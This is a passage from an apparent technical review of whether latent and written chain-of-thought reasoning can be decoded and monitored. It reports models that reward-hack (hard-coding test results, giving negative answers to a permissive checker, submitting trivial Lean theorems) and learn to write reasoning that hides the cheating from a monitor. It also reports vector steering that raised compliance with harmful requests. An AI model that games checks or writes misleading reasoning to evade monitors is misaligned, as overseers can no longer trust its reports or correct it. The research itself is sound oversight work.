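| Answer only | 18.3% | 0.824 |
| Answer only, with geometric loss | 13.1% | 1.049 |
| Staged, with geometric loss | 23.2% | 1.097 |

The two models with the most readable states are also the two most accurate, a pattern Chen and colleagues emphasise. But the staged model with the geometric loss, in the bottom row, has the least readable states and is still more accurate than every model trained on answers alone, as well as the model that answers with no reasoning (18.7%). This is unlikely to come from one lucky measurement, because its accuracy stayed between 23.0% and 23.2% through the last five stages of training. Across the six rows, the rank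 correlation between readability and accuracy is 0.6. Randomly ordering six models would give a correlation at least that high about one time in eight.

The bottom row has two possible explanations. The states may contain little information about the written steps, in which case a model can gain accuracy from latent reasoning that doesn't resemble the reference solution. Or they may contain the information in a form that the probe can't read, in which case the model is using information that the auditing tool misses. Chen and colleagues say that their estimate depends on the probe's capacity and may be too low. Either explanation would count against the claim that performance will keep latent reasoning auditable.

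The probe may also penalise states for lacking information that the model doesn't need. In the employee problem, a first state that held only 180 would be enough for the later steps, but the probe would still score it lower for failing to reproduce "600 × 30/100". Some of the gap between the staged model and the one with reconstruction could therefore come from states that hold the results but not the calculations behind them. Those calculations would be useful to an auditor, but the model may be no worse at maths without a record of them.

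Another problem is that the model produced the probed states under different conditions from normal use. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers put the earlier steps into the model's context as written text, had the model produce six latent vectors for the next step, and gave the probe the last one. In normal use, the earlier steps exist only as latent states, and during training the model had one or two vectors per step. For the third step, "180 + 60 = 240", the probed state therefore comes from a model that already has 180 and 60 written in its context. The probe measures how well a model encodes one step when the previous ones are correctly written out. An auditor would have to read a whole chain of latent states, in which an early mistake can carry through to the end.

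The probe's loss rises along the chain, which Chen and colleagues attribute to small errors that accumulate from one latent state to the next. But if the earlier steps were in the context as correct text, errors could not have accumulated in this way. The later steps may simply be harder to predict.

Even at the best loss in the table, 0.375 nats per token, the probe gives the correct token a probability of only about 69% (geometric mean). For the least readable model, the probability is 33%. An equation such as "600 × 30/100 = 180" has about nine tokens in this data set's notation, so at 69% per token the probe would give the complete equation a probability of only about 3%. This is a rough calculation for a small probe, and a better decoder, or one that always picked the most likely token, would do better. Still, a low average loss does not ensure that the whole chain is readable. *What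 Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the decoded text counts only if it contains every intermediate result of the reference solution in the right order. Its own method, which also has a dedicated decoder, passed on about half of the questions, more often than any of the methods it was compared with.

A direct test of the prerequisite claim would be to train a model to keep its accuracy while making its states as hard as possible to decode. If accuracy always collapsed, the claim would look much stronger. Comparing six ways of training GPT-2 can't settle the question, because each changes several things at once.

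### Whose reasoning is the standard

Generative reconstruction measures readability against a reference solution, so it assumes that one exists and that it shows the right way to reason. The second assumption is doubtful in the employee problem, where the reference solution adds the 180 promoted employees to the 60 who got a bonus. This treats the two groups as separate, but nothing in the question rules out an overlap. If all 60 employees with bonuses were also promoted, 420 people got neither, so the answer could be anything from 360 to 420. A careful reasoner might notice this, but the loss would penalise a latent state that represented the doubt instead of "180 + 60 = 240".

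A model can also reach 360 in two short steps, by subtracting 30% and 10% from 100% to get 60%, then taking 60% of 600. A model that uses this route still has to produce a first state that decodes as "600 × 30/100 = 180". Training may lead it to adopt the reference route, in which case the decoded text describes what it does. Or it may learn to store the reference step alongside the values it actually uses, since a vector of 768 numbers has plenty of room for both. The decoder's loss can be equally low in either case.

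People wrote only a small part of the reference solutions, although the impact statement describes the resulting reasoning as "aligned with human logic". The original GSM8k training set has about 7,500 problems, and GPT-4 generated much of the material that expanded it to 385,000. The final data set contains only equations, with the explanations in ordinary language removed. The latent states therefore have to match what is largely another model's arithmetic.

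School maths is also an unusually easy case, because the correct steps are short and few. An agent that must find a fault in a large program, or decide whether to tell a user about a mistake, has no agreed sequence of steps to follow. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that needing annotated steps limits how far their method can scale. A developer could use another model's written reasoning as the reference, but the hint experiments showed that written reasoning often omits what influenced the answer, and a decoder trained on it would learn to reproduce those omissions.

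Training each latent state to match a single reference step may also hurt performance, if latent states are useful partly because they can hold several candidate steps at once. Cui and colleagues found that strong supervision makes latent models less likely to rely on shortcuts, but also limits how many possibilities their states can hold. A developer who wants a model to search through many possibilities may therefore have a reason not to train for readability.

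When a decoder has learned from correct solutions, it can be hard to tell whether its output describes the model's reasoning or just a typical correct solution. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded text agreed with the final answers of a model that reasons about images. Their best version averaged 0.53 when the answer was correct and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take this gap as a sign that the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, but it is weak evidence, because a decoder that always printed the correct solution would also agree with right answers and contradict wrong ones. The low score on wrong answers is a practical problem too, since an overseer who wants to know why a model went wrong needs text that leads to the wrong answer.

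The claim about deception has less evidence than the claim about performance. Chen and colleagues gave none of their models a reason to deceive and did not test whether reconstruction would expose or prevent deception. Their loss rewards a state for containing the reference step but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. The reference solutions also contain no dishonest steps, so the decoder never learns to describe one.

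### Information about actions instead of words

Mutual information is measured between two variables, and Chen and colleagues get readable states because they chose written steps as the second one. *MIRTH* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a different second variable. Its model controls a robot arm, taking in camera images and an instruction such as "Place the brown kiwi on the cutting board" and outputting a series of movements. Between input and output, it has a small set of reasoning tokens, which are learned vectors rather than words. Sun and colleagues decided against training these tokens on text because written descriptions of a robot's plans are expensive to collect, and many different descriptions can fit the same movement.

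They trained these tokens to be informative about the robot's situation and about what it does next. For each example $i$ in a batch of $B$, the model computes one vector that summarises the reasoning tokens, $z_i^R$, and another that summarises the action, $z_i^A$. The loss rewards it for matching each piece of reasoning to its own action and not to the others in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ra}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(z_i^R, z_i^A)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\big(s(z_i^R, z_j^A)/\tau\big)},$$

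where $s$ measures similarity and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from poor ones. A second loss of the same form matches the reasoning to the context, meaning the images and the instruction.

Like the decoder's loss, this gives a lower bound on mutual information:

$$I(\text{reasoning}; \text{action}) \;\geq\; \log B - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ra}}.$$

If the reasoning contains no information about the action, the model can do no better than chance at picking the right one of the $B$ actions. The loss is then at least $\log B$ on average, and the bound guarantees nothing. When the model makes every match correctly and with near certainty, the loss is close to zero and the bound is close to its maximum of $\log B$. With batches of 64, the bound can therefore guarantee at most $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, however much information the tokens hold.

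The mutual-information objective made little difference to the robot's performance. On a set of long simulated tasks, the full model succeeded 95.3% of the time, compared with 94.5% without the mutual-information losses and 93.9% without any reasoning tokens. The reported uncertainty on the 95.3% figure is 1.1 points, so the losses may have had no effect on performance. The tokens did become organised by task. When Sun and colleagues plotted them, tokens from tasks that involve opening containers clustered separately from those for picking things up and putting them down.

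An overseer with a suitable probe could presumably tell from the tokens what kind of task the robot was about to do. That might help stop a dangerous movement before it starts, but it wouldn't explain why the robot had chosen it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised the tokens for information flow and not for human readers, and that this makes the model's decisions hard to audit before it acts. A company that reported high mutual information for its latent states would therefore tell an overseer very little unless it also said what the information was about.

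## Hidden steps that can be decoded but may not be used

One model trained by Chen and colleagues shows that a decoder loss alone doesn't make latent states useful. The model had six latent states from the start and learned from final answers and generative reconstruction, without staged training. It got 18.2% of problems right, compared with 18.3% for the same design without the decoder and 18.7% for a model that answered immediately. Chen and colleagues conclude that making a step recoverable "does not guarantee causal utilization".

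Their explanation is that the decoder and the answer influenced the model's training separately. The answer's gradient was large at the first state and weak at the other five, as it had been without the decoder. On this account, the model stored just enough information in each state to meet the decoder's objective and computed its answer without using most of the states. Staged training prevents this, because the model has to predict the next written step from the latent states before it.

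But it isn't clear that these states were readable. Chen and colleagues' probe had a loss of 0.775 nats per token on them, compared with 0.824 for the model without the decoder and 0.375 for the best model. The decoder loss had therefore closed only about a ninth of the gap between those two models. The states may have been unused because they contained little information, or the probe may have read the wrong state. It always read the sixth state, after the earlier steps had been written out in the context. If this model learned to store each step in the state with the same number, there was no step for the sixth state to store in a four-step problem. The loss of the decoder used in training would help show which explanation is right. Chen and colleagues also relied on gradients to infer that the states were unused. Changing the states and checking whether the answer changed would have given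 stronger evidence.

### What perfect reconstruction leaves open

Even a perfect decoder could leave most of a latent state unexplained. A written step of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$ has an entropy of at most $n\log_2|V|$ bits. A state with $d$ dimensions, each of which reliably carries $B$ bits, can hold up to $dB$. For GPT-2, with a step of 12 tokens and an assumed 4 reliable bits per dimension, this gives

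$$12 \times \log_2 50{,}257 \approx 187 \text{ bits} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 768 \times 4 = 3{,}072 \text{ bits}.$$

The step needs at most about a sixteenth of the state's capacity. The figure of 4 bits per dimension is only an illustration, but even at 1 bit per dimension the state would have four times the capacity the step needs. Chen and colleagues present this extra capacity as an advantage of latent reasoning, but note that it can also fill with noise and spurious correlations.

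Mutual information can be written in two ways (with the state $L$ rounded to finite precision, so that its entropy is finite):

$$I(L;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid L) = H(L) - H(L \mid S).$$

The reconstruction loss pushes down $H(S \mid L)$ but leaves $H(L \mid S)$ free, which is the uncertainty about the state for someone who has read the step. If reconstruction is perfect, $H(S \mid L)$ is zero and

$$H(L \mid S) = H(L) - H(S).$$

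A state filled to capacity would then hold at least 3,072 − 187 = 2,885 bits that the decoded step doesn't determine. Two states could both decode as "5 × 8 = 40" while one of them also recorded that the user would prefer a small total, and the decoder's loss would be the same for both.

Much of the remaining capacity may hold noise or harmless details of the question, but the rest of the training objective rewards the model for storing anything there that improves its answers. Engels and colleagues could limit the remainder in DiffusionGemma by discarding everything except a few readable tokens, but a decoder loss sets no such limit. The answer might therefore depend on the decoded step, on something else in the state, or on neither, if the model goes back to the question.

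### Removing, swapping and erasing states

The simplest intervention is to stop the latent reasoning early. Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured what share of its latent states a model needed before its answer stopped changing. On GSM8k, the GPT-2 models needed 69% with Coconut and 54% with CODI, while the Llama-3.2-1B models needed 23% with Coconut and 38% with CODI. On two logic tests, ProsQA and ProntoQA, none of these models needed more than 4%. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 99% of their steps, depending on the task.

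In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) replaced the latent states for each question with those from another question. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained with Coconut's method to use five latent states, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The swap changed 8% to 23% of answers and barely affected accuracy, which went from 60.9% to 61.0% for Llama 3 8B. Swapping written chains of thought between questions changed 53% to 75% of answers, and Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%.

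Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer the models by training a probe to tell harmful requests from safe ones, then adjusting the model's vectors just enough that the probe classified a harmful request as safe. The two Llama models complied 50% and 58% of the time when the vectors of a written chain were adjusted, compared with 5% and 0% for latent states. The difference was much smaller in Qwen 2.5, which complied 12% of the time with a written chain and 10% with latent states.

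Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's latent states are placeholders and that the base model does the reasoning. That conclusion is too broad, because the models learned latent reasoning on ProntoQA, one of the two tests on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that models hardly needed their latent states. Zhang and colleagues may therefore have swapped states that the models had never had reason to rely on, and done so on a kind of question for which the models had never learned to use them.

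Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, made a smaller change. They set one of a model's six latent states to zero, let the model compute everything after it as usual, and counted how often the final answer changed:

$$\text{Flip}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\tilde{y}_i^{(t)} \neq y_i\big],$$

where $y_i$ is the normal answer to question $i$ and $\tilde{y}_i^{(t)}$ is the answer with state $t$ erased. On GSM8K, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers or more. On CommonsenseQA, the rate mostly stayed below 10%. Coconut models were generally more sensitive than CODI models, and models built on stronger base models were less sensitive with either method. These rates could be too low as measures of use, because another state may hold a copy of the erased information. They could also be too high, because a vector of zeros is unlike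 anything the model met in training.

Li and colleagues also traced which later steps a change affected. In written chains, each step mostly influenced the next. In latent chains, influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early state to the last. So a decoder could print three correct steps in the right order even though the model hadn't used the second to reach the third.

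They took yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently from one attempt to the next, and estimated its support for each answer at every latent state. Scoring the two answers with the model's usual output suggested that it had settled on one early, but a separate readout from the same states showed substantial support for both until the last step. This support for both answers could be decoded but wasn't reflected in the model's output, so an overseer with only the second readout might think the model was still undecided.

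### Readable patterns without the mechanism

Researchers have treated readable patterns in latent states as evidence of how a model reasons. Hao and colleagues saw a search in Coconut's states, and Shen and colleagues saw intermediate results in CODI's. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) checked whether the same patterns appear in models that lack the supposed mechanism.

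Their main control follows Coconut's staged schedule but doesn't feed any vectors back. It replaces the latent states with learned pause tokens, whose inputs are the same for every question. On ProsQA, it showed the same apparent search as Coconut. On maths problems, its pause positions yielded correct intermediate results more often than CODI's latent states did, but it solved only 26.4% of the problems, compared with CODI's 41.8%. This counts against Chen and colleagues' claim that readable information sets the limit on performance, at least when the models compared were trained differently.

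Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent states. The table shows accuracy with and without them. "Mixed stages" is a Coconut model that trained on an example from a different stage of the training schedule 30% of the time.

| Training method | Logic, GPT-2 | Maths, GPT-2 | Maths, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% | 51.7% → 49.4% |
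| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% | 44.6% → 23.5% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% | 26.8% → 3.9% |

Coconut's 7.7% accuracy in maths without its latent states probably overstates how much it relies on them, because some of the loss probably comes from putting the model in a situation it never trained for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe got a much higher 16.8% from a GPT-2 model trained to answer immediately. The mixed-stages result may instead understate the model's reliance on latent states. GPT-2 did better without them, possibly because its training kept returning to examples with full written solutions, so it wrote out its steps when the latent states were removed.

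Dilgren and Wiegreffe avoided this problem by training single models to answer in three ways: immediately, with written steps or with latent states. A GPT-2 model trained this way with Coconut's method solved 22.1% of maths problems with latent states and 22.4% when answering immediately. With CODI, latent states raised the score from 27.8% to 33.7%. On the logic tests, the difference was never more than 0.4 percentage points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that the apparent advantage of latent reasoning on those tests comes from training on worked solutions and not from the extra computation. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) similarly argues that the benefit in a chess model comes from its weights and not from a latent scratchpad. Coconut's maths result is harder to interpret, because learning all three modes at once cut its score with latent states from 33.1% to 22.1%. The model may have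 learned to use latent states less well than a model trained only to use them.

Aswal and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They gave a model the wrong question, then restored selected vectors from its run on the right question and measured how much of the original output returned:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restored}}}{D_{\text{wrong}}},$$

where each $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output. A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. On ProsQA, restoring latent states recovered nothing. On maths, restoring all of them together gave the strongest recovery in the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI, even though the question in the prompt was still wrong. This is good evidence that these states carry information that determines the answer, though it doesn't identify which part of the information matters.

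Removing the latent states from the Llama version of Coconut cut accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%, but restoring them recovered almost nothing. A model can therefore depend on having latent states without getting much of its answer from their contents.

### States that can be steered

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* is more favourable, describing latent states as faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps and as a way to steer the answer. It tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained with the Coconut or CODI method. Small edits to an early state, aimed at a particular answer, changed 21.5% to 24.1% of answers, about twice as many as removing every latent state (10.7%). Similar edits during normal use raised every model's accuracy on all four tests (GSM8K, two other maths sets and a commonsense test), but only by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

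The edits show that latent states can influence answers, but not that the model normally relies on the decoded steps, because the experimenters chose directions that favoured an answer and didn't replace one step with another. Aswal and colleagues found that states can be steerable even when a model doesn't need them. They identified the directions in each state that most affected the model's loss. On ProsQA, erasing those directions made no difference, but amplifying them by up to 100 times changed answers in Coconut and in the pause-token model much more often than amplifying random directions did. They therefore regard influence as a matter of degree. This seems right, but such strong amplification may also produce states that the model never reaches on its own.

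The same paper's transplant experiment fits its conclusion less well. Replacing a question's whole latent sequence with one from another question changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% for a transplanted written chain. The paper emphasises that 48.3% of the latent transplants shifted the model towards the donor question's answer. If that figure counts how often the donor's answer became more likely, a random disturbance would produce about the same result. Using another question's latent states also did less damage than using none, so these models seem to have depended more on having some latent states than on having the right ones.

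### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. Where researchers tested both arithmetic and another kind of task, arithmetic answers depended more on latent states. A maths problem has intermediate values that the model must compute before it can continue, and a small network can't always do that in one pass. Each ProsQA question offers two categories to choose between, and a model can evidently learn to pick the right one while it reads the question.

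Stronger base models also need latent states less on the same problems, because they can do more in a single pass. This probably explains why the Llama version of Coconut needed only 23% of its states on GSM8k, while the GPT-2 version needed 69%. We can't conclude from this that capable models ignore their latent states in general, because none of these studies tested a large model on problems hard enough to require them.

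Training method also has a large effect, which varies with the base model. CODI's states were useful in maths with both base models, while Coconut's carried the answer in GPT-2 but apparently not in Llama. Mixing the stages of Coconut's training schedule made the states almost unnecessary. Auditors can therefore learn little about one latent model from an audit of another, even if the two share an architecture.

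### Editing the decoded step

A claim that a decoder reads a model's reasoning should pass a more specific test than any of these. Suppose a decoder turns one latent state in Carmen's puzzle problem into "5 × 8 = 40". The experimenter edits the state as little as possible until the decoder prints "5 × 9 = 45", leaves the question alone, and lets the model compute the remaining states and the answer. If the model uses the step, it should now say 75. An answer of 62 would show that the state matters, but not that the decoder had read it correctly. Over $N$ such edits,

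$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i, z_i') = y_i'\big],$$

where $z_i'$ is the edited state, $\hat{y}(x_i, z_i')$ is the answer the model then gives to question $x_i$, and $y_i'$ is the answer that follows from the edited step.

Swapping in the whole state from a nine-sudoku version of the problem, as in the first section, would be easier, but an answer of 75 might then depend on something in that state that the decoder doesn't read. For the same reason, the test needs a control edit that changes the state by a similar amount without changing the decoded text. The answer should stay at 70. If it changes, the decoder is missing part of what the model uses.

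Several existing experiments cover part of this test. Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked decoded steps by changing one number in the question that a step relied on, in three different ways, and looking at whether the result in the latent state changed to match. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they could verify a complete chain of steps for 93% of correct answers if one successful check per step was enough, and for 67% if all three had to succeed. A model that had copied its 40 from a leaked answer key would fail such a check, since the 40 would not change with the number of sudokus. But the check doesn't establish that the answer depends on the latent state. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite an experiment by Cywiński and colleagues (2025) that comes closer to showing this. It replaced vectors inside a CODI model and confirmed that the model needed the intermediate results stored there.

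Failing the test would be harder to interpret than passing it. The model might redo the multiplication using the original numbers in the question, or it might have a second copy of the 40 in another state. The edit might also change the decoder's output without changing anything the model responds to. Experimenters could reduce these risks by reading the edited state with a separately trained decoder and by editing every state that contains the value.

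The test also works only if the step has a definite consequence. In arithmetic, replacing 40 with 45 implies a new total. If a decoder indicates that the model thinks a user wants reassurance, an overseer would first have to work out how removing that thought should change what the model does.

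## Rewarding written reasoning that makes the answer predictable

When a model reasons in text, an overseer can read it without a decoder, but the text may have little to do with what the model then does. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose rewarding a model for reasoning that makes its output predictable. Unlike reconstruction losses, which tie a latent state to a step of a worked solution, this reward ties the chain of thought to the model's own output, so a developer needs neither worked solutions nor labelled examples of misbehaviour.

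### What reading the reasoning can add

Anwar and colleagues describe each attempt at a task with four variables. $X$ is the prompt, $Z$ is the chain of thought, $O$ is the output, and $Y$ is the property an overseer wants to know about, such as whether code cheats its tests. The model writes $Z$ after reading $X$ and produces $O$ from both. $Y$ depends only on $X$ and $O$.

Imagine two ideal monitors that know exactly how the model behaves. One sees only the prompt, and the other also sees the chain of thought. If $\delta$ is the difference in their accuracy, then

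$$0 \leq \delta \leq \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)},$$

where $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is the mutual information, in nats, between the reasoning and the property for someone who already knows the prompt. If the reasoning adds 0.02 nats, reading it can improve accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. The bound is less useful at higher values. When a yes-or-no property is equally likely either way, guessing is right half the time, so the gain can't exceed 50 points, and the bound already allows that much at 0.125 nats.

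The paper also calculates the minimum information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy. If the prompt gives no clue about such a property, the reasoning must supply at least 0.12 bits for the monitor to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90%, and 0.92 bits for 99%.

To train on $I(Y;Z \mid X)$, a developer would have to decide in advance what to look for and label examples of it. Anwar and colleagues instead use the information between the reasoning and the whole output, which has two parts:

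$$\underbrace{I(O;Z \mid X)}_{\text{whole output}} = \underbrace{I(Y;Z \mid X)}_{\text{monitored property}} + \underbrace{I(O;Z \mid X,Y)}_{\text{rest of the output}}.$$

Neither part can be negative, so if the reasoning contains no information about the output, it contains none about $Y$ either, and an ideal monitor gains nothing by reading it. But reasoning can be informative about the output and still be useless to the overseer, because all the information may be in the second part. For example, an overseer who reads a plan to loop over a list and store the sum in a variable called "total" learns a good deal about the code that will follow, but not whether it also has a special case for each test.

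The paper adds that $I(O;Z \mid X)$ is above zero whenever a model needs its chain of thought to do a task, which would give some support to the argument that necessary reasoning is easier to monitor. But the claim fails when the prompt alone determines the output. Suppose a model can solve Carmen's puzzle problem only by writing out the steps, and gets 70 every time. The reasoning then has no uncertainty about the output to reduce, so the mutual information is zero. An ideal monitor would know from the prompt that the answer will be 70, but a real monitor might not, and could learn a lot from the written steps. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover how reasoning can help a monitor by making information easier to extract.

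The theory also leaves out properties of the process that produced the output, such as whether the model knew it was in a test. Honesty is often such a property, since a lie and an honest mistake can produce the same output.

A real monitor has to work out from the reasoning what the model will do, and then decide whether that counts as misbehaviour. It can go wrong at either point, and its loss of accuracy compared with the ideal monitor is at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where

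$$\epsilon \leq \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(O \mid X,Z)\,\|\,q(O \mid X,Z)\big)\big]}_{\text{information gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g(Y \mid X,O)\,\|\,v(Y \mid X,O)\big)\big]}_{\text{elicitation error}}.$$

Here $\pi$ gives the model's actual probability of each output, $q$ gives the monitor's estimate of that probability, $g$ is the correct judgement of an output, and $v$ is the monitor's judgement. If a model writes that it will do the task "the usual way", and the monitor doesn't know that this means hard-coding the test results, the error is an information gap. If the monitor foresees the hard-coding but accepts the model's excuse for it, the error is an elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation errors to be the main problem for now, because current models are bad at encoded reasoning.

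An appendix extends the theory to models that reason partly in text, $Z_T$, and partly in internal states, $Z_L$. Seeing both, rather than only the text, can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z_L \mid X,Z_T)}$. An ideal monitor that sees only the text is therefore less accurate only if the internal states contain information about $Y$ that the text lacks.

### Comparing sixteen attempts

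During training, the model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and the reward compares them. For attempt $i$, with reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$, the score is

$$\hat{I}_i = \ln \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \ln\left[\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)\right].$$

The first term measures how likely the output is given the reasoning that preceded it. The second measures how likely the same output is, on average, given the reasoning from all 16 attempts. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.05 given each of the other 15. The average is $(0.8 + 15 \times 0.05)/16 \approx 0.097$, and the score is

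$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.097} \approx 2.1 \text{ nats}.$$

If all 16 pieces of reasoning make the output equally likely, the score is zero. The maximum is $\ln 16$, or about 2.8 nats. Anwar and colleagues divide the score by the length of the output so that longer outputs don't get larger rewards. They then multiply it by a constant $a$, cap it at a constant $b$, and add it to the other rewards.

The score therefore rewards reasoning that distinguishes one attempt from the others. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem. In eight it hard-codes the test results in the same way, in the other eight it writes the same general program, and each chain of thought makes clear which program will follow. Every attempt scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If the model hard-codes the results in the same way in all 16, every attempt scores zero, whether all the chains of thought disclose the hard-coding or none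 do, so the reward can encourage a model to disclose what it is doing only while its behaviour varies.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is correct or whether it led to the answer. A model that states its answer first and then makes up a justification can score as well as one that works the answer out.

Some kinds of cheating score badly even when the model admits to them. A hard-coded program copies the tests in the prompt, so it is easy to predict without the reasoning. A general program can take many forms, so the reasoning can do more to make it predictable. This may be one reason the reward reduced both cheating and misleading reasoning in the experiments.

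### Three tasks with a loophole

Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on three tasks that a model could cheat at. In the coding task, the model had to pass two visible tests, so it could cheat by hard-coding the two expected results. A hidden third test checked whether the program worked in general. In the maths task, the automatic checker accepted the right answer or any negative number. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and earned the reward if its translation compiled. It could cheat by submitting a theorem whose statement was just "True". Another AI model judged whether each translation was faithful.

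The models and the monitor were all 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. To make sure the models found the loopholes, the researchers first trained the coding model on some hard-coded solutions and told the maths model that negative answers earned more reward. The monitor read the prompt and the chain of thought, but not the output, and judged whether the model was cheating.

The table shows results from the end of training. "Task" is the reward with the loophole. "Monitor" is a reward for reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag, and "information" is the score described above. "Labels" is a reward for reasoning that leads the monitor to the correct verdict, so computing it requires knowing whether the model cheated. Coverage is a rating from 0 to 4 of how completely the reasoning sets out the path to the answer.

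| Task | Rewards | Monitor accuracy | Cheating | Properly solved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task | 92.5% | 95.7% | 3.3% | 0.81 |
| | Task, monitor | 28.5% | 72.0% | 25.4% | 1.67 |
| | Task, monitor, information | 88.9% | 11.9% | 71.2% | 2.60 |
| | Task, monitor, labels | 94.4% | 5.5% | 79.3% | – |
| Maths | Task | 31.9% | 99.1% | 0.6% | 2.13 |
| | Task, monitor | 6.4% | 96.9% | 1.4% | 3.27 |
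| | Task, monitor, information | 94.3% | 1.3% | 19.0% | 3.33 |
| | Task, monitor, labels | 94.4% | 0.7% | 25.6% | – |
| Lean | Task | 16.0% | 85.1% | 13.6% | 0.98 |
| | Task, monitor | 0.8% | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.97 |
| | Task, monitor, information | 51.2% | 25.8% | 23.3% | 2.47 |
| | Task, monitor, labels | 80.8% | 6.3% | 31.9% | – |

Rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor made its reasoning much more misleading. In the coding task, the model cheated less for about the first 400 training steps, then learned to describe a general solution while submitting hard-coded results. In one example, it wrote that it would go through the items and leave out any nested ones, but its program only recognised the two test inputs. Adding the information reward greatly reduced cheating on all three tasks.

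If a model rarely cheats, a monitor can be right most of the time without catching any cheating. For the models trained on the information reward, a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right 88.1% of the time in coding, 98.7% in maths and 74.3% in Lean. The actual monitor did barely better than this in coding and worse in the other two. In Lean, at least 23% of all its verdicts were false alarms. The high accuracy in coding and maths therefore comes largely from the drop in cheating. That drop is valuable, but these figures don't show how well the monitor would catch the cheating that remains.

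Individual examples are mixed. In one attempt at a coding problem, a model trained with the information reward wrote "let's just hardcode the solutions for these specific cases", and the monitor caught it. In another attempt at the same problem, the model described a general method but submitted the same hard-coded answers, and the monitor didn't catch it.

GPT-5.4-mini assigned the coverage scores, a separate check on the reasoning, using a method from Emmons and colleagues. It also rated legibility, meaning how easily a person could follow the text, at 3.9 out of 4 or higher in every case. The information reward raised coverage substantially in coding and Lean, but high coverage doesn't mean the reasoning is candid. In maths, the monitor reward raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27 while the monitor's accuracy fell from 31.9% to 6.4%. A detailed account of a genuine solution can apparently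 earn a high rating even if the model then submits something else.

The main results held up with other models. In Lean, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model cheated 83.2% of the time with the task reward alone, 97.6% with the monitor reward added, and 18.4% with both the monitor and information rewards added. Training against a different monitor caused damage less consistently. When a Llama model with a prompt describing the loophole monitored the maths task, two of three runs without the information reward cheated little, and the third learned to evade the monitor. A better-informed monitor can therefore make this kind of training safer, but not reliably.

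The information reward also has drawbacks. Models trained with it solved 71.2% of the coding problems, 19.0% of the maths problems and 23.3% of the Lean problems, compared with 78.3%, 23.6% and 34.1% for models trained directly on the true goal, without the loophole. The constants $a$ and $b$ also need careful tuning. For a 3-billion-parameter coding model, too low a cap failed to stop the cheating, and too high a cap led to very simple reasoning and programs that didn't work. Raw scores for one DeepSeek model were almost a hundred times smaller than for Qwen, so it needed a much larger $a$. The researchers could compare settings because they knew which answers were cheating. Developers who don't know this would find it hard to choose a setting, even though the reward itself needs no labels.

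### Misleading reasoning without pressure from a monitor

In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that monitors can become much less reliable when developers use the monitors' feedback in training. Anwar and colleagues say this made it natural to assume that reasoning becomes misleading in response to pressure from a monitor. If so, developers could keep the chain of thought trustworthy by never rewarding or penalising it.

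The results with the task reward alone show that this isn't enough. The maths model cheated on almost every question, but the monitor was right only 31.9% of the time. In Lean, the monitor was right 16.0% of the time. The models wrote what looked like genuine reasoning and then exploited the loophole, even though they weren't rewarded for hiding it. On a geometry question where the answer was 1, the maths model discussed the triangle's areas and then answered −1.

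The coding model cheated 95.7% of the time, but the monitor was right in 92.5% of cases because the model often wrote that it would hard-code the results. The paper doesn't explain why the coding and maths models differed. In maths, a model can cheat by adding a minus sign at the end, so training may have put little pressure on the model to change its earlier reasoning. But hard-coding two results also takes little thought, and the coding model mentioned it anyway.

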